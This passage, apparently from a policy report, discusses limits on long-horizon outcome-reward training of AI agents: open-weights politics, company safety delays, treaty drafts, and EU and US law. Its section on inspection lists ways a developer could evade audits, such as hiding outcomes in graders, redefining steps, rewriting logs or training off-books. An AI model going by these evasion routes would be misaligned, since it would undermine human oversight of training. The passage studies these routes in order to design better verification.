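| Competes through open weights | High if its users want long-running agents | Highest, because adoption is its main advantage | Low, because users can train the weights themselves |
| Hosts or tunes models made by others | Indirect | High, because it has fewer models to offer | Highest for specialist training services |
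| Sells chips | Indirect, through less computing per task | Moderate, because fewer firms run their own models | Low |

These ratings are judgements, and a firm may belong in more than one row. Google, for example, sells hosted models, publishes open ones and rents out computers.

### Who signed the open-weights letter

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open models. A group of companies responded on 24 July with an open letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

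Reports differ on how many signed the open-weights letter. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware) gives 25 at launch, and CBS News gives more than 70. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and the letter's page gives more than 270 on 3 August. The simplest explanation is that companies kept signing.

The first list of signatories fitted the companies' commercial interests. Tom's Hardware noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, though this is true only of models they had made themselves, since Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's through its cloud. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three largest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google later signed, but signing required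 little of them, because both publish some open models alongside their closed flagships and the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

Nvidia's interest is the most direct. A closed model runs in a few companies' data centres, and those companies can bargain over chips or design their own. An open model can run anywhere, and thousands of firms may need to buy or rent processors for it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X, and Fortune (2026) notes that he has also called Chinese open models "excellent". CoreWeave, Together AI and Fireworks AI, which rent out computers or host open models, signed too. These interests make the number of signatories poor evidence about safety, but they do not make the letter's arguments wrong, and the Hugging Face case supports the one about defenders.

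Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his position in a statement the company published a few days later. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weights models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would miss the people he worries about, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He preferred three narrower measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another), and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

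Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus while a defence takes years to produce. He wanted to settle the question by testing each model.

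Amodei's measures would also benefit Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and action on distillation would fall mainly on the Chinese developers that undercut its prices, though he says protection from competition has never been his goal. The testing requirement is more even-handed because Anthropic would have to meet it too.

Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply discusses limits on training objectives, but two of his measures are relevant. A crackdown on distillation would make it harder for outsiders to give a limited model long-horizon habits by copying another agent's work. Mandatory testing would help only if the testers added the missing training first, and he does not say whether they should. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique and would target only unlawful uses, so they would probably resist any rule that treated such copying as a way around a limit.

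### Would one company bind itself alone?

Adopting a cap alone is expensive because customers can switch to a rival. Suppose two companies each sell $10 billion of agents a year. If one adopts a cap and 40% of its sales move to the other, its sales fall to $6 billion and its rival's rise to $14 billion. If both adopt the cap and customers buy 5% less from each, both sell $9.5 billion. The cap therefore costs a company $4 billion if it acts alone, but $0.5 billion if both adopt it. Even under the shared cap, either company could gain $4.5 billion by dropping it while the other kept it. The actual cost of a shared cap could well be modest. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, makes the general point that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

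Anthropic's history supports this reasoning. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that commitment with safety roadmaps, goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan argued that one company's pause does not make the world safer while others keep developing models quickly.

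Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion in the month it withdrew it, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the higher valuation caused the change. Kaplan's argument would be as strong for a poor company as for a rich one. Anthropic had also retreated earlier. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards without first defining the fourth in the detail it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that a later revision had superseded that promise.

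The companies nevertheless accepted several costly delays later in 2026. Besides the summer's pauses in reinforcement learning, OpenAI stopped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. Liu reports that OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated news report, states that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

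On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. It is unclear whether this was the delay mentioned in the prospectus or an extension of it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to any incident, and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of another. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

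Six weeks is a long delay in this business. Amodei put the gap between leading American companies at only a few months, and a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's growth gives a rough estimate of the lost revenue. thezvi gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If the whole growth curve slipped by six of a quarter's 13 weeks, revenue at any given time would be about 16% lower, because 1.45^(−6/13) ≈ 0.84. On third-quarter revenue, that is about $2.6 billion a quarter. The true loss is probably smaller, because growth does not depend only on the next model and Anthropic can make up some of the time.

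Investors did not obviously object. Anthropic's recently listed shares were up 8% around the time of the announcement, according to Financial Times figures in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). One day's price is weak evidence, since other news also affects it. AI shares had fallen sharply in September, after Amodei first called on the whole industry to slow down.

The delays also left most current business unaffected. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September call and said the call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research. It announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it disclosed the new date for pretraining. The delay was partly meant to protect the weights from theft, which any company with a valuable secret would want to do.

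The companies chose the length of each delay, could end it when they were satisfied, and then resumed the same kind of training. A limit on reward type or training horizon has no natural end date, and it affects the agents on sale as well as those planned. If rivals keep improving their agents with outcome rewards, a company under the limit falls further behind every quarter. The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February is a closer comparison than the delays, because it too would have bound the company for as long as a safety problem lasted, whatever its competitors did.

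In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports that in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed voluntary cooperation between the laboratories under a legal waiver from the American government. As part of his plan, he promised third-party evaluators the same access to models as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI immediately said his company would do the same, and the promise was easy to match because evaluators don't make a product worse.

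A company might therefore offer a conditional cap that would take effect when named competitors adopted the same one and lapse if they abandoned it. This would remove most of the cost of going first, but not the $4.5 billion temptation in the example. A rival could also hide the discount factor in its training run much more easily than it could hide a postponed launch.

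## Could governments require it and check it?

A company that caps its training on condition that its rivals do the same needs to know whether they have complied. A government that wrote the cap into law would need to know this too, as would two governments that signed a treaty. The cap amounts to a few settings in a training program, and testers can't reliably tell from a finished model how its developer scored it during training, so somebody has to inspect the training itself.

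### What an inspector would need to see

Suppose a law allows outcome rewards in episodes of up to ten tool calls and requires process rewards in longer ones. An inspector would probably start with the reward code, which computes each score and assigns credit to the model's actions. The code shows the discount factor and whether each step gets credit only for its own score, which was the only difference between the two agents in MONA's coding experiment. It shows much less if another model produces the score, because an immediate score can include a prediction of a distant outcome, as the sales predictor's did. In that case, the inspector also needs the scoring model's training data and a record of any retraining.

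The environments show when an episode ends and whether files or messages survive into the next one. A developer can reinterpret the rule without lying by defining a step as everything an agent does in a working day. A horizon of one step then satisfies the wording but still rewards a day of uninterrupted planning. To prevent this, the law would have to define a step by something countable, such as tool calls or minutes.

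Episode logs record what the model did, what score each action received, and whether the score came before the next step. But a developer could write the log afterwards. To rule this out, the developer could send the inspector a digital fingerprint of each score during training. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the record, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the record. The fingerprints reveal nothing confidential, and the inspector can later compare them with the full log.

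The strongest check uses checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. The inspector takes one checkpoint, repeats the declared training from there and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer secretly used other rewards for that stretch, the weights will differ. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, but a random sample is usually enough. If the developer cheated in a share f of the stretches and the inspector repeats n of them, the chance of catching it is

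P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a developer cheats in 2% of the stretches of training and an inspector repeats 100 stretches chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them contains cheating is about 87%. But large computing clusters rarely give exactly the same result twice, so the inspector must tolerate small differences, and a small violation might go unnoticed. The inspector can also repeat the scoring done by a program or a fixed model, but has to accept a human reviewer's scores from the log. Human approval, which many people would trust more than a model's, is therefore harder to verify.

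| Evidence | What it can confirm | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Discount factor and how credit reaches each step | Hide the outcome in a grader that predicts it |
| Environments | Length of an episode and what carries over | Define a step very broadly |
| Episode logs | That scores came before later results | Write the log afterwards, unless an inspector holds fingerprints |
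| Checkpoints | That the declared program produced these weights | Rely on human scores that nobody can repeat |
| Compute records | That no large undeclared run took place | Split the run, or use chips that nobody has declared |

Even a perfect audit of the declared run would miss training that took place elsewhere. A developer could train an agent on outcome rewards in an undeclared data centre, record its work, and train the declared model to imitate the records. Inspectors would see an ordinary supervised run. To catch this, they would need to know where all the training data came from and what every large group of chips was doing.

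Employees may be a better source than any of these records. Changing a discount factor leaves no physical trace, but several engineers will know about it. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the same formula gives a 64% chance that at least one does. These figures are invented, and a company could reduce the number of people who know. But a law that protected and paid whistleblowers would cost little and would work for limits on reward type as well as limits on compute.

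### Why treaty proposals count compute

Most proposals for international limits avoid these difficulties by regulating the amount of computation. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that expects superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the abilities of the resulting system, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they settle for compute as "an available proxy".

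Compute is much easier to inspect than a reward. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, a handful of companies make the essential parts, and a very large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and power use. A limit on the number of operations also suits a treaty, because the parties can't easily dispute its meaning. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Earlier proposals also chose to limit compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Keep the Future Human* would have the hardware report its use to an international agency, which could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

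A treaty based on compute can limit the size of a long-horizon training run or require its developer to declare it. But it can't by itself determine whether the run uses process rewards or outcome rewards, because counting operations doesn't reveal the difference. Compute thresholds for release have the same drawback.

### MIRI's draft and open models

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit somewhat below what developers used to train models such as DeepSeek-V3. It would set a separate limit of 10²³ for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Only runs above 10²² would need advance approval.

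The separate limit responds to open weights. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, many of them already public. They consider it impossible to stop people from using these models but possible to stop large modifications. The articles on training and chips restrict what downstream developers can do with published weights by controlling the chips they would need, but do not forbid anyone to publish weights.

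For training runs between 10²² and 10²³ operations, the draft gives inspectors nearly everything in the table above. The developer must show its training code, training data and an estimate of the compute, and hand over checkpoints on request. American and Chinese inspectors must both be physically present, and both must approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on a list that a technical body maintains, and the draft's definition of training methods expressly includes reinforcement learning algorithms.

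The technical body could use that list to limit training objectives by approving reinforcement learning with process rewards and leaving out outcome rewards over long horizons. The draft doesn't propose this, and its definitions and training article don't cover reward type or horizon. The list is mainly meant to keep out new methods that would yield more capability from the same compute.

The limit would stop the hypothetical $1 million programme from the earlier examples. By the draft's estimate, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips take about 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, so they would take 73 days, or roughly 28,000 chip-hours, to reach the post-training limit of 10²³. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that costs about $56,000, so the $1 million programme would use about 18 times the limit.

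Smaller runs are a weak point. A run costing less than about $5,600 at the same price needs no approval, and fine-tuning an open model on records of a long-horizon agent's work might well cost less than that. The draft also allows groups of up to 16 H100s, worth around $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But the limit for modifying existing models is ten times lower, and the same chips would reach it in ten weeks. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the 753 billion weights of GLM-5.3 at one byte each. A private group could therefore break the post-training limit on unmonitored equipment, though that would still be illegal.

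The limits also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite research that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so after three years 10²³ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ today. To compensate, the draft lets the technical body's director lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days, and would also ban research that makes training more efficient. That is a lot to ask of governments, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the regime does not yet exist.

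### Plan A

The other leading proposal, "Plan A", relies on openness. It was published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the plan as a verified deal between the United States and China to slow down, be radically transparent and spread AI widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

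Plan A would give inspectors and the public most of what they need to check a cap. Anyone could read the training code, and *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay supporting the idea, describes outsiders running their own fine-tuning experiments. An outsider who suspected that a grader was predicting sales could test for that. The version Kokotajlo and his colleagues prefer keeps the weights, some datasets and some hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training) secret. The discount factor is a hyperparameter, so a deal that capped training horizon would have to make that setting public.

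The plan sets no cap itself, but participating countries would see each other's research, discuss whatever worried them and perhaps agree to ban it. Long-horizon outcome rewards could be banned this way if enough governments considered them unsafe. *AI 2040*, a critical response posted on the forum GreaterWrong, objects that the deal contains no procedure for reaching such decisions. This is a serious gap for a limit on training objectives, because experts disagree about it and the limit would hurt some countries' companies more than others.

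Plan A is much stricter on open weights than the MIRI draft. It would keep the strongest models' weights inside secured data centres, because a leak would speed up secret projects and make misuse easier. Outsiders would get structured access instead, including the ability to buy computing time for experiments. Of these proposals, Plan A comes closest to connecting rules on training with rules on weights, though it restricts the weights for security rather than to preserve a cap.

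Gaps in chip tracking are one reason to tie limits on training objectives to limits on releasing weights and fine-tuning access. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could track 98.5% of AI chips. If the world had 20 million of them (an invented figure), 300,000 would remain untracked. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 chips, so most of the untracked chips would be in small groups. Such groups are nearly useless for pretraining a frontier model but adequate for modifying one whose weights have been published, so untracked chips matter more as open models become more capable.

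### Who should carry the duty

A treaty on this scale is a long way off, but governments can also act through domestic law. The main question for domestic law is whether to regulate the developer who publishes or hosts a model or the people who modify it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out three options, which governments could combine.

A government could regulate downstream developers directly, for instance by requiring them to register, document their changes, test the modified model and report incidents. This is the only one of the three options that lets a regulator stop a risky modification of an open model before it does harm, but it would involve a very large number of people. Williams and colleagues cite more than 900,000 models on the Hugging Face platform, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The Manhattan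 Institute, an American think tank, counts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. Spending one hour on each would take an official about 75 years of full-time work.

Such a law would therefore need a criterion that picks out the few modifications that matter. Williams and colleagues suggest that it should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too inclusive. The size of the training run is easy to measure but a poor proxy. They cite Davidson and colleagues, who found that most of the enhancements they studied improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The use of outcome rewards over a long horizon would be a much better proxy for the risk that training-objective limits address, but an inspector would find it hard to measure and easy to game. The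 trigger suggested earlier, which combines reward type with lineage compute, might work best, since honest companies would mostly report themselves.

Alternatively, a government could make the original developer limit what others do. The developer might have to monitor fine-tuning and revoke access, vet customers, or block modifications above a certain size. Williams and colleagues give 10% of the original compute as an example threshold, which would permit nearly all the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues studied. On a hosted service, a regulator could instead require the caps on graders, episode length and credit discussed earlier, and inspect the provider rather than its thousands of customers. With open weights, the original developer can't monitor or block anything after release, so a duty on it becomes a rule about whether to publish. It can still attach a licence, warn users,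 and include a "buffer" for likely modifications in its safety assessment, which works like the margin δ in the release rule.

The lightest option is for governments to clarify how negligence law applies and publish guidance. Courts normally step in after the harm, so this is a weak defence against an agent that escapes control. But it may work for a software company that removes a limit without knowing it. Williams and colleagues want developers to share information about a model's capabilities and limitations. A regulator could extend this by requiring developers to disclose in a notice that they trained the model under a limit, and which kinds of further training would remove it. The notice would cost almost nothing, and a company that ignored it would find it harder to claim in court that it could not have known.

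Williams and colleagues expect rules on the original developers to be necessary. They would add duties for downstream developers only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Downstream developers could probably do so with any capable open model released under a limit on training objectives.

### The European one-third rule

The European Union has the most developed law on this point. Under its AI Act, a developer who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. Guidelines published by the European Commission in July 2025 say this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the developer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which for a model with systemic risk means a third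 of 10²⁵ operations.

The duties on providers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation, which the EU's Court of Justice could overrule. When Williams and colleagues were writing, a few months before the guidelines appeared, the EU's AI Office expected the law to cover very few downstream developers.

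Suppose a hospital group uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a model on 500 doctors' notes. If the model makes eight attempts at each note, goes through the set ten times and writes 3,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 120 million tokens. Generating a token and training on it takes about 8 × 10¹¹ operations in a model with 100 billion active weights, so the job needs roughly 10²⁰. The rule rightly doesn't cover a job this small, but it also doesn't cover much larger ones. For example, $1 million at $2 an hour buys 500,000 chip-hours, or 24% of the 2.1 million OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b.

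| Training run | Share of the original compute | EU guidelines | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital billing codes, on a model that took 10²⁵ operations | 0.001% | No new provider | No approval needed |
| The earlier invented run of 10²⁴ operations, on a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.25% | No new provider | Forbidden |
| $1 million of training on gpt-oss-120b | 24% | No new provider | Forbidden |
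| $1.5 million of training on gpt-oss-120b | 36% | New provider | Forbidden |

The rule also works against a training-objective limit, because its threshold is a fraction of the original model's compute. A downstream developer that starts from a larger, and usually more capable, model can do more training without acquiring any duties. The base model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations leaves room for 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations of outcome-rewarded training, more than five times the compute used for all of gpt-oss-120b's training. This is reasonable for the Commission's purpose of sparing small firms the paperwork for a model they did not build, but it is a poor safeguard against somebody restoring what the original developer left out.

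A developer whose training run is large enough to make it a provider could still use outcome rewards. It would have to document its model and, if the model has systemic risk, evaluate it, reduce the risks and keep it secure. Europe could come closer to protecting a limit on training objectives without a new statute. It could treat a change of objective as a reason to count someone as a provider, whatever the size of the run, and expect systemic-risk evaluations to include versions that testers have trained further.

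### What American export controls can reach

The American government has shown that it can cut off access to a model within days. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. The government later removed the controls, according to the National Committee on United States–China Relations, which says this was the first time the government had treated a frontier model, rather than the underlying chips, as a controlled item.

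The order's legal basis was uncertain. It was an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. The Harvard Law Review blog raised the unsettled question of whether a provider exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. According to an article in Lawfare, it is far from clear that remote use of a model is an export under the existing rules. The same doubt would apply to reinforcement fine-tuning on an American server, where a foreign customer changes the weights but never receives them. Sending a closed model's weights abroad is more clearly an export.

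American export rules generally don't cover information that anyone may obtain and pass on, so they mostly don't reach published weights. The Biden administration's framework on AI diffusion, which the Trump administration dropped in 2025, applied its controls on weights only to closed models. An essay in Just Security argues that controls on open models would be easy to get around and would damage American influence. It recommends choosing a form of release according to each model's risk, which is close to a release threshold. Khawam concludes that controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, since adding long-horizon training to an open model takes many more of them than running it. According to a separate Just Security essay, even chip controls are likely to gain time rather than decide who leads, because open releases and fine-tuning communities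 have spread innovation around the world.

Export controls are therefore poorly suited to enforcing a cap. They restrict who receives a technology and where, while a cap limits what anyone trains it to do. An American company that removes the limit from an American open model at home exports nothing until it sells the result abroad.

### Voluntary audits and a proposed trade

The US government's main step on the companies themselves is a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could examine reward code and episode logs, but auditors check a company against its own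 commitments, and no signatory has committed to a cap on reward type or horizon.

Some of the pressure in American policy is for more open releases. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. It attributes part of this gap to irregular American releases, which developers can't plan around. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats such as the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute recommends granting it only if the laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations.

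The proposal could both help and hinder limits on training objectives. Antitrust authorities might regard a joint agreement to cap agents as collusion, because the companies would be agreeing to sell a less capable product. A safe harbour that covered such an agreement would remove this obstacle to the conditional cap described earlier. But if the companies then had to publish models trained under the shared cap, anyone could remove it, and evaluators would be under pressure to approve each release on time. Independent evaluation could resolve this conflict. If evaluators tested versions with the missing training added, and could hold back a model that failed, the companies could still meet their schedule with smaller models. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the range between models too weak to compete with Chinese ones and models too risky to publish may be narrow.

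### China and the talks with Washington

Any rule on open weights that left out China would miss many of the strongest open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government wants both development and security and has not decided how to balance them. Many observers thought Xi Jinping had decided in favour of open weights when he called for encouraging "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. But Webster points out that the second of the speech's four main points was about security and controllability, and that the speech ended with a call for better measures against loss of control. A Chinese regulation on generative AI similarly places equal emphasis on development and security.

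Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. China has also gained considerably from open models, which have put its technology into products around the world, attracted investors and talent, and undercut American companies on price. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, where the supplier gives away one part and sells the rest of the system around it.

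Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the Chinese government's mind, because it already monitors domestic internet use closely and the most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for it to change course. Neither concern has much to do with long-horizon training, but Xi's remark about loss of control suggests the government might be open to restricting it. DeepSeek's risk policy, described earlier, suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer would accept conditions on release, including conditions related to loss of control, without giving up open weights.

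After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, Reuters reported. They could raise the subject there. Each has reasons not to act alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries paused, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. A Chinese ban on open releases would likewise leave the market for open models to others.

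An agreement to cap training objectives is well beyond what such a dialogue is likely to produce soon. Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. For training-objective limits, the two governments could begin by agreeing on definitions of a step, an episode and an outcome reward. Each side's inspectors could also audit a small sample run that the other side had deliberately falsified. Neither government would have to reveal a commercial model, and both would learn whether inspectors can check compliance with the cap.
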